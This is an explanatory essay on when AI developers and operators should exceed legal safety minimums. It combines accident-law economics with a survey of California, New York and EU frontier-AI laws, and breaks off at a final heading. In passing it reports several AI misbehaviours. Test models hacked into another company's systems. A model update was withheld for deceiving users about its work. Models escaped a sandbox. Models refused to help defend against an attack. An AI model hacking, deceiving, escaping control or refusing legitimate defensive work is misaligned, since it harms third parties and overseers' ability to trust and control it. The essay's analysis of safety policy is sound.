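# When AI firms should take more safety precautions than the law requires

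## What it means to go beyond the legal minimum

Firms that develop or use AI systems must obey safety rules, much as carmakers and drug companies must, but they may choose to do more than the rules require. Scholars in the economics of accidents have long studied when people and businesses should do more, and they have worked out fairly exact answers for drivers, restaurants and blasting contractors. The question is newer for AI firms, whose products change faster than governments write rules for them.

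Suppose a company has trained an AI model and complied with every applicable law. Its engineers propose one more safeguard: software that monitors the model and alerts a person if the model tries to break into another computer. Building the software would delay the release by six weeks. No regulator has asked for it, customers are waiting, and a competitor may launch first. The company has to decide whether to build it anyway.

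OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a similar choice in the summer of 2026. In July, models it was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and extending automated monitoring to work it had not covered before. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Astra's release had slipped by some weeks.

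A precaution, which economists also call care, is anything a firm spends, delays or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. OpenAI's monitoring used computing power, and its pause took time. It also gave up a product in September 2026, when it decided not to release Astra 6.1, an update that behaved more deceptively than its predecessor (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Delay matters most where a firm cannot undo a release. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) describes one such case, in which OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pointed out that the company could not take back the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once they were public.

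The legal minimum is the set of precautions that statutes and regulations require of a firm, whether or not harm occurs. Any precaution beyond that minimum is voluntary, even if the firm adds it to avoid lawsuits, keep customers or head off future rules.

It can be hard to tell voluntary precautions from legal requirements. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Such a policy may begin as a voluntary precaution, but a statute can require the developer to follow what it has published, in which case part of the policy becomes part of the legal minimum.

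The firms that face these decisions are developers, which train AI models, and operators, which run them in products, services or workplaces. A hospital that buys a model to sort referrals is an operator. It cannot retrain the model, but it can have a nurse check the results or limit which records the model can open. Some firms are both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and runs ChatGPT.

### Expected harm and when to stop spending

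A firm can nearly always do more for safety, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Economists start from expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. A 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage is an expected harm of $10,000, the average damage per occasion if the firm took the same risk many times.

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would do 100 units of monetary harm, and the party that might cause it can choose among three levels of care.

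| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total cost to society | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2 more. Moderate care therefore gives the lowest total of care costs and expected harm, even though high care would mean fewer accidents.

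The same reasoning gives a general rule when a firm can adjust its care by small amounts. If the firm spends *x* dollars on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident would do *h* dollars of harm, counting everyone affected, then society's total expected cost is *x* + *p(x)h*. The firm should keep spending as long as one more dollar of care reduces expected harm, *p(x)h*, by more than a dollar. The socially best level of care is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

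A developer weighing the six-week safeguard would have to guess at most of these figures, and the rule's result would be only as accurate as those guesses. The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain small loss with the same expected value. Shavell assumes this for simplicity, but many people would pay more than the expected harm to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe.

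The drawbacks of a precaution need as much attention as the harm it is meant to prevent, because some of them affect people outside the firm. Kobie reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and having it give up lazily when it meets an obstacle. Strict safeguards can also block legitimate requests. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models while fighting off the July attack, but they refused to help, so it resorted to an openly available Chinese model.

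### Regulation before harm, liability after it

The law can push firms towards the right level of care in two ways. Regulation sets requirements in advance, such as speed limits and fire codes, and an inspector can check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Liability requires firms to pay for harm after it has happened.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) uses restaurants to compare the cost of enforcing safety through regulation and through negligence law. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm and is worth having. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only restaurants that have had a fire. Only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers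 have one, so the average cost for those restaurants is $5 each.

Courts examine few cases, so they can examine each one closely. After a restaurant fire, a court will typically consider many more things than the fire code covers. Shavell therefore concludes that obeying regulations should not protect a firm from a finding of negligence. His model depends on the generous assumptions that regulators and courts never make mistakes and that a check costs the same after a fire as before it, although a fire may well destroy the evidence.

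Liability takes two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. In the table, a firm under strict liability faces total costs of 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. These are the same as society's costs, and the firm picks moderate care because its total is lowest. If the court treats moderate care as due, a firm under negligence can expect to pay 15 with no care, 3 with moderate care and 6 with high care, so it also picks moderate care.

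Negligence and strict liability lead to different behaviour when care has many parts and a court can observe only some of them. A court can often establish how fast a driver was going, but it can hardly establish how often the driver checked the mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver no reason to check more often, whereas strict liability does, because the driver will pay for any crash. For an AI developer, the equivalent of checking the mirror might be staff attentively reading the alerts from a monitoring system.

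Shavell (1984) argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that whether liability or regulation better suits an activity depends on whether officials or firms know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argued that society usually does best to use both, because regulators know too little about the risk and firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

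### When a firm should consider doing more

A regulator might require moderate care of every firm because moderate care is best for a typical firm. Three conditions would make additional care worthwhile.

The firm's own risk may be unusually high. If accidents were twice as likely at every level of care, society's total cost would be 22 with high care and 23 with moderate care. A precaution may also cost the firm unusually little. If high care cost it 4 instead of 6, the total would be 12 with high care and 13 with moderate care. Or the rules may not address the risk at all, so that the legal minimum is no care. A firm that voluntarily spends 3 would then prevent 5 of expected harm.

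Astra seems to pose an unusually high risk. Forlini reported that it was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. A rule that suited most AI products would probably require too little of OpenAI for Astra.

### Society's interest, the firm's profit and the firm's duty

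People who argue about voluntary precaution often do not distinguish between what is best for society, what is profitable for the firm, and what the firm ought to do when the two differ. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The spending rule counts every cost and harm across society, whoever bears them, and has to allow for what other firms will do. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument about society's interest may be correct, but it also suits a company that would prefer not to pause, so it needs evidence about how competitors would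 behave.

A firm choosing how much care to take to maximize its profit counts only what it spends on care and the part of the harm it expects to pay for. With no liability, the three levels of care in the table cost it 0, 3 and 6, so taking no care is the most profitable. Moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm, so even a strictly liable firm still saves money by taking no care if it expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm.

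Because firms care about customers and reputation, a voluntary precaution can be good business, and taking one is only weak evidence that a firm sacrificed anything. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, yet it restricted Astra's most advanced abilities in that field to a small group of partners, Forlini reported. That presumably cost it some business. Withholding Astra 6.1 may have cost it less, because that model did not always tell people what it had or had not done, and few customers would want an assistant like that.

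What a firm should do when safety does not pay is an ethical question. The best-known dispute in business ethics is about whom a company should serve. Shareholder theorists hold that managers should run it in the interests of its owners. Some argue that managers have promised to do so, and others that a manager with one clear goal has less room for self-dealing. Stakeholder theorists want managers to balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the firm, including workers, customers and neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that this dispute is about how to use the money left over once a firm has met its obligations. Both camps accept that morality limits how a firm may pursue its ends, so even a manager who believes in serving shareholders has to ask how much risk the firm may impose on outsiders.

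One answer is the philosopher Joseph Heath's market failures approach. Heath argues that markets should be free because competition tends to produce efficient results, but that it does so only under certain conditions, such as good information and prices that reflect real costs. Firms should therefore not exploit failures of those conditions, for instance by harming strangers without paying for the damage. On this view, a developer should not treat a gap in the law, or its own inability to pay for a disaster, as permission to take less care. The approach is less clear about how far a firm must go when less careful rivals would take its customers.

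Writers on product safety have proposed several views of a manufacturer's duties. On the contract view, a manufacturer need only disclose the risks of what it sells. The due care view adds a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent injury. On the social costs view, the manufacturer must also pay for injuries that happen despite disclosure and due care. The last two views correspond roughly to negligence and strict liability. However, all three developed around the buyers of products, and the contract view in particular does little to protect third parties. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, so a warning to buyers would not have reached it.

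## Why one standard for all firms leaves the riskiest doing too little

A regulator writes one rule for many firms and often cannot tell which of them could do the most damage. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) analyses this problem. It shows for which firms a well-chosen rule is still too lax, and when the fear of lawsuits will lead those firms to take more precautions than the rule requires.

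### A standard that suits the average firm

In the model, all firms that spend *x* dollars on care have the same chance of an accident, *p(x)*, and each extra dollar lowers that chance by less than the dollar before it. Firms differ only in *h*, the harm an accident would do, and each firm knows its own *h*.

For any one firm, the best level of care still minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, so 1 = −*p′(x)h*, where *p′(x)* is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar spent on care. The same drop in that chance prevents more expected harm when *h* is larger, so the best level of care rises with *h*.

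The regulator knows how *h* varies across firms but not each firm's *h*, so it has to choose a single standard, *s*. The average cost to society is then *s* + *p(s)E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm. This is the formula for one firm with *E(h)* in place of *h*, so the best single standard is the level of care that would be best for a firm of average harm. That standard makes firms that could do less harm than average take more care than is worthwhile, and it lets firms that could do more harm take too little. Without liability, these riskier firms will take too little care, because extra care costs them money and brings them nothing.

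In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident, *h*, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, with an average of $55,000. If a firm spends *x* dollars on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)* = e^(−0.1*x*). An accident is certain if the firm spends nothing, and each extra $7 or so halves the chance. The best level of care is 10 ln(0.1*h*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the average firm this is $86.12, which is also the best uniform standard. The table applies the formula to three firms.

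| Harm if an accident happens | Best care | Expected harm left at the $86.12 standard | Total cost at the standard | Lowest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69.1 | $1.8 | $87.9 | $79.1 |
| $55,000 | $86.1 | $10.0 | $96.1 | $96.1 |
| $100,000 | $92.1 | $18.2 | $104.3 | $102.1 |

The riskiest firm should spend $6 more than the standard requires, because that would prevent about $8 of expected harm. The least risky firm has to spend $17 more than it should, also to prevent about $8. In this example, the standard therefore causes a larger net loss at the least risky firm (about $9) than at the riskiest (about $2).

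That result depends on how evenly Shavell spread the harm across firms. If his example also included a firm that could do $550,000 of harm, ten times the average, and such firms were too rare to change the average, that firm's expected harm would be $100 when it only met the standard. Spending another $23 on care would cut that to $10. The case for going beyond a uniform standard is therefore much stronger where a few firms pose most of the risk. This may be true of AI, since a handful of developers train the most capable models while thousands of operators use AI for routine work.

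### What liability adds

Now suppose that a firm must meet the standard and is also strictly liable for harm, but may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. If *q* is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is the value of the firm's assets, the firm minimises

*x* + *p(x)* *q* min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit behaves as if the harm were only $30,000. Shavell's examples of harms that firms may escape paying for include nuclear accidents, which can cost more than a company is worth, and lung cancers that nobody can trace to a particular workplace.

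Each firm takes the care that the standard requires or the care that minimises its own costs, whichever is greater. This gives the regulator a reason to lower the standard, because firms that fear lawsuits enough will stay above it and low-risk firms will stop wasting money on excess care. Shavell worked out the best standard for three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The last column follows from the formula, and the best level of care for the riskiest firm is $92.1 in all three cases.

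| Assets and chance of suit | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects | Care the riskiest firm takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm | $88.8 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm | $84.2 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | all | $86.1 |

When firms have $80,000 of assets and face a 90% chance of suit, nearly all of them go beyond the legal minimum out of self-interest. The $70 standard is right for society even though it is far too low for most of the firms that must obey it, because the regulator is relying on liability to make them take more precautions. A firm in this position cannot infer from a low standard that the risk is low.

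With $70,000 and 65%, the riskiest firm takes $84.2 of care, slightly less than it would under the $86.12 standard alone. This is worthwhile for society because the savings at safer firms exceed the losses from less care at the riskiest ones. The formula gives similar average total costs of $96.0 with both tools, $96.1 with the standard alone and $96.2 with liability alone. Shavell ranks liability alone ahead of the standard alone in this case, but the formula makes liability alone about five cents more expensive, so it is best to treat the two as equal.

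With $60,000 and 50%, no firm does more than the standard requires. Liability alone would lead even the riskiest firm to spend only $80.1, so the threat of lawsuits changes no firm's behaviour, and the regulator would gain nothing by lowering the standard.

This is because the min(*h*, *y*) term caps what a firm can lose at the value of its assets, so possible harm beyond that amount gives the firm no financial reason to take more care. Two firms with $60,000 each, one able to do $60,000 of harm and the other $600,000, would choose the same care out of self-interest, although the second should spend $23 more than the first.

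### Evidence that firms discount harm they cannot pay for

According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially once they could avoid less liability through bankruptcy. Small firms also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This fits the model well, since the law changed what small drillers stood to lose.

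There is no comparable measurement for AI. According to an article on the law faculty's blog (University of Oxford, 2025), the leading AI firms spend too little on safety because of their inability to pay damages, competition between developers and the slow pace of regulation. This argument is theoretical, but it is plausible for harms large enough to bankrupt any company.

Shavell assumes that firms obey the standard, and says imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. That may be too optimistic for firms with very large liabilities. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes fossil fuel companies with cleanup obligations so large that regulators avoid enforcing the rules against them. Enforcement could push such a company into liquidation and leave taxpayers with its abandoned wells and mines. If the same thing happened in other industries, the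 firms that lawsuits deter least would also face the weakest enforcement.

### How courts can change the result

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that Shavell's case for combining regulation and liability depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If victims sue only half the time, courts could double the damages. More generally, they could award *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the chance of a suit. A firm would then expect to pay for all the harm it does, as long as its assets covered the larger award.

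In Shavell's case with $70,000 of assets and a 65% chance of suit, these larger awards would lead every firm that could do up to $45,500 of harm to take its best level of care, even without a standard. Adding a standard below $84.2 would only make some low-risk firms overspend, and adding one above $84.2 would make liability irrelevant. Schmitz proves more generally that when all firms have equal assets, combining a standard with liability is never better than using the right one alone. Here the larger awards alone would lower the average total cost to about $95.6, compared with $96.0 under Shavell's combination. Setting these awards would require courts to have a good idea of how often injurers escape lawsuits.

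Schmitz then let firms' assets differ. If enough firms are poor and the rich ones are rich enough, combining a standard with liability works best, because the standard controls the poor firms while liability makes many of the rich ones do more. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability. This version of the model may be more useful for AI, since the industry includes both start-ups and some of the world's richest companies. But larger awards cannot make a firm pay money it does not have. In the $70,000 case, the riskiest firm would still take only $84.2 of care when it should take $92.1.

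These calculations assume strict liability. Shavell thought negligence would give broadly similar results, but in the numerical example it does considerably better for most firms and fails abruptly for the riskiest. Suppose courts know each firm's risk and require exactly its best level of care. With $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, a firm that could do $80,000 of harm can spend $89.9 on care and owe nothing, or spend $80.1 and expect to pay another $10 in damages, for a total of $90.1. Adequate care is therefore slightly cheaper. For an otherwise identical firm that could do $100,000 of harm, adequate care costs $92.1, so spending $80.1 and risking damages is cheaper. The switch comes at about $81,500 of harm, and the firms above it, roughly the riskiest fifth, all drop to $80.1 of care.

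De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, show how a modest standard can prevent this. If the law required at least $88 of care, the riskiest firm could no longer spend only $80.1. Spending $88 would leave it with about $4.5 in expected damages, for a total of $92.5, so it would do better to spend $92.1 and owe nothing. A legal minimum below the best level of care can therefore lead a firm to take the best level, if a court would demand it.

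Firms usually do not know exactly how much care a court will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, modelled that uncertainty, leaving out bankruptcy and the chance of escaping a lawsuit. If *C(x)* is the cost of care, *A(x)* the expected harm and *R(x)* the chance that a court would find the firm's care inadequate, the firm minimises *C(x)* + *A(x)R(x)*. Extra care helps the firm by reducing both the expected harm and the chance that a court will blame it for an accident.

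The balance depends on how uncertain the firm is. If it has a good idea of how much care the court will require, it tends to take too much, because a little extra care greatly improves its chance of winning. If it has almost no idea, a little extra care hardly affects the verdict. The firm then gives less weight to the harm, since it may escape blame, and takes too little care. The working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives car accidents as an example of a settled standard and genetic engineering as an unsettled one. AI looks more like genetic engineering because it has few precedents.

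In this model a regulatory standard always increases care, because the firm knows that no court will accept less. This helps only if firms would otherwise take too little care, and in that case the best standard is lower than the best level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later supplied a missing step in the proof. Schmitz's more serious objection was that the regulator in this model knows enough to impose the best level of care directly, which makes liability unnecessary. Shavell's model avoids this problem because its regulator cannot see each firm's risk.

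### Cheap precautions and missing ones

With small changes, the same model also covers a firm whose precautions are unusually cheap and a firm whose rules omit a useful precaution.

Suppose a unit of care costs most firms $1 but costs one firm only 50 cents, and let *x* now be the number of units. That firm should minimise 0.5*x* + *p(x)h*, which it does by taking 10 ln(0.2*h*) units of care. At the average harm of $55,000 this is about 93 units, compared with 86 for a firm that pays full price. The extra 7 units cost the firm about $3.50 and prevent $5 of expected harm.

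Care costs some firms less than others. A large developer, for example, may pay much less to extend its existing monitoring software to another product than a new company would pay to build such software. Halving the cost of care raises the best level of care as much as doubling the harm does. A firm that pays half the usual price should therefore exceed the standard whenever it could do more than $27,500 of harm, which is half the average. So even a firm with below-average risk cannot assume that the standard is enough.

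Let *z* be spending on a precaution that the standard does not mention. Society's cost becomes *x* + *z* + *p(x, z)h*. A firm that spends the required *x* should still spend on *z* as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 and halves the remaining chance of an accident. At the $86.12 standard, the average firm has $10 of expected harm left, so the safeguard prevents $5 of harm and is worth buying. The same is true for every compliant firm that could do more than $44,000 of harm.

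Self-interest may not be enough to make the riskiest firm exceed the standard either. With $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the firm expects to pay only about $5.5 of the $18.2 in expected harm that remains once it meets the standard. The $4 safeguard would prevent about $9 of that harm but save the firm less than $3, so a firm considering only its own costs would not buy it.

Liability is better at getting firms to take missing precautions when they can pay damages. Shavell (2018) argues that strict liability then encourages even the kinds of care that courts cannot check. In *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, Bhole and Wagner (2008) studied firms that can take both observable and unobservable care and may escape paying damages. They found that combining regulation with strict liability can improve outcomes even when firms have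 enough money to pay.

A standard that omits a good precaution may also require too much of the precautions it includes. If the average firm bought the $4 safeguard, its best spending on ordinary care would fall from $86.1 to $79.2, but the law would not let it cut back. Buying the safeguard while still meeting the standard would reduce the firm's total cost to society by $1. If the rule let the firm spend less on ordinary care in exchange, the reduction would be nearly $3.

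### When the regulator knows something firms do not

So far each firm has known its own risk perfectly. Shavell also considered a version in which the harm has two parts. Only the firm knows the first part, which depends on its circumstances and is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second, which is the same for every firm and is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The regulator might know it from medical or ecological research that firms have not mastered. Whether firms or regulators know more about AI probably depends on the risk.

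Firms in this version assume that the shared part will be about average, so they underestimate the harm an accident would do if the shared part is $20,000. An accident at a firm whose own part is $0 would then do $20,000 of harm, and the firm should spend $76 on care. But if it has $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, it plans for roughly $10,000 of harm and spends $68.

| Shared part of the harm | Best standard without liability | Best standard with liability |
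|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

When the shared part is $0, firms are already more careful than they need to be, so no standard is needed on top of liability. When it is $20,000, the standard has to be much higher to make up for their mistake. Underestimation, limited assets and missed lawsuits all reduce the harm that a firm takes into account, so their effects add up. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suspects that AI firms underestimate their risks, citing overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and favours a larger role for insurers, who would profit from correcting such errors.

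Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell firms what it knows, perhaps because the information is too technical. But each value of the shared part leads to a different standard, so a firm that understood how the regulator chose the standard could work backwards from $81 and learn that the danger was greater than it had thought. It would then have reason to reconsider precautions that the standard doesn't cover.

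### How much depends on the assumptions

Like the basic spending rule, the model assumes risk neutrality, meaning that only average losses count. Trout considers this reasonable for most firms. If society instead counted every dollar of harm as two, the best level of care in Shavell's example would rise by about $7 for every firm, but firms' own incentives would stay the same.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite work by Beard showing that a firm unable to pay for all the harm may sometimes take too much care rather than too little. If an accident happened, the firm would lose the money it had spent on care to victims anyway, so part of its care is effectively free. This matters most when care uses up a large share of the firm's assets. The effect would be negligible in Shavell's example, where care costs less than $100 and assets are at least $60,000.

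Shavell also assumes that everyone knows *p(x)*, which AI developers can only guess at. In the example, a firm that plans for half its true expected harm spends about $7 too little on care and raises the total cost to society by $3.1. A firm that plans for double the true figure spends $7 too much and raises the total by $1.9. Underestimating the harm therefore costs more than overestimating it by the same factor, which is a reason to lean towards extra care when the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The exact amounts depend on the example's exponential formula and would differ if precautions had another kind of diminishing returns.

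The assumption that a single firm controls each accident is the hardest to accept for AI, because an operator may misuse a model that its developer could have made safer. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* analyses accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows what care costs the other. Care by one party makes a lawsuit less likely for both, so each benefits from the other's care and both take too little.

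Rules that cover only one of the parties can make this worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer builds a general-purpose model and another company adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the second company alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would. Moving liability from one company to the other may change very little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that if the law splits a fixed amount of liability between a model's provider and its business customers, the provider raises its fees to cover its share, and spending on safety stays the same. Increasing the total liability could raise or lower that spending. A developer deciding how much care to take therefore has to consider how its customers will respond, and cannot treat a legal minimum for them as a substitute for its own precautions.

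## Finding what the law requires and which risks it leaves out

An AI firm's legal minimum for safety precautions in December 2026 depends on whether it develops models or operates them, how much computing power it has used for training, how much revenue it earns and where people use its products. The main laws for developers of the most capable models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* notes. These laws mostly require developers to document, publish and report their safety practices, and seldom specify how much precaution a developer must take.

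### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same thresholds and applies from 1 January 2027.

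The EU threshold is ten times lower. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a company must meet the AI Act's safety requirements if it has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The EU's Code of Practice sets out steps developers can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies.

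| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations | at least 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | more than $500 million | more than $500 million | none |
| Risks | weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and certain crimes by unsupervised models; models evading control | same as SB 53 | weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
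| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both American laws cover only catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

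A developer that last checked its legal obligations in January 2026 would need to check again. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had applied to developers since August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, impose fines and make companies withdraw models. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably be able to examine only a few models closely.

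The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal any state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could also raise the legal minimum. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by 4 December.

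### What developers have to do

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

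A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under it.

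SB 53 does not specify how low the risk must be before a developer releases a model, or which safeguards the model needs. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far assessors were involved, but it could probably comply while hardly using them. In Shavell's model a regulator chooses the standard of care, *s*, but California has each large developer write its own. That could suit an industry in which risk varies widely, because a developer with an unusually dangerous model can promise more. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives each developer a reason to promise little.

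The fines are small compared with the cost of many precautions. California's highest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If following the framework meant a delay that cost more than $1 million, a company that considered only that fine would save money by breaking its promise. The EU could fine the same company $300 million.

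The RAISE Act goes a little further than SB 53. A large developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. It must also file a statement identifying its main owners, renew the statement every two years and help pay for the office that administers the law. That office may add reporting requirements, so New York could require more of developers without another vote in the legislature.

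The EU Code comes closest to requiring particular precautions. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a new frontier model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. Signatories must at least protect their models against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. But many of the requirements use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the developer decides how much precaution to take unless the AI Office disagrees.

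### Rules, principles and disclosure

Lawmakers can regulate AI developers with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol, or with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares the two. Rules are cheaper to enforce and tell developers more clearly what they must do, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better to new circumstances.

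A regulator who does not know which behaviour would make a model safer will tend to do better with a principle than a rule. A rule makes more sense when the regulator knows what works, or has too few staff to argue with each company about what a principle means. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, urgently build their own expertise, and add more rules as safety practices mature. This advice assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If the second is right, principles would achieve little without close supervision.

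The EU has followed this advice more closely than California has, although 36 evaluators is a modest start. SB 53 sets precise rules for paperwork and deadlines but hardly any requirements, specific or broad, for how safe a model must be. It also gives no agency the job of judging whether a developer's framework is good enough.

Requiring disclosure can still be a sensible first step for a government that knows little, because the reports may show which rules it should write later. California's legislators gave a similar reason, writing that incident reports would help the government monitor and respond to new dangers. But industry resistance also helps explain why the law requires so little. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only after lawmakers had softened it to overcome that resistance. A developer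 therefore cannot assume that lawmakers left out a precaution because they thought it too expensive for the safety it would bring.

Some laws make the legal minimum clearer than others. A company that must report an incident within 15 days can easily check whether it has done so, and anything faster is voluntary. But if it must give evaluators "adequate" access, it cannot be sure how much the law requires. Another week of testing might be a voluntary precaution, or the AI Office might later decide that the law required it. When the extra week would be a small burden, this uncertainty is itself a reason to allow it.

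### What a gap in the law tells a firm

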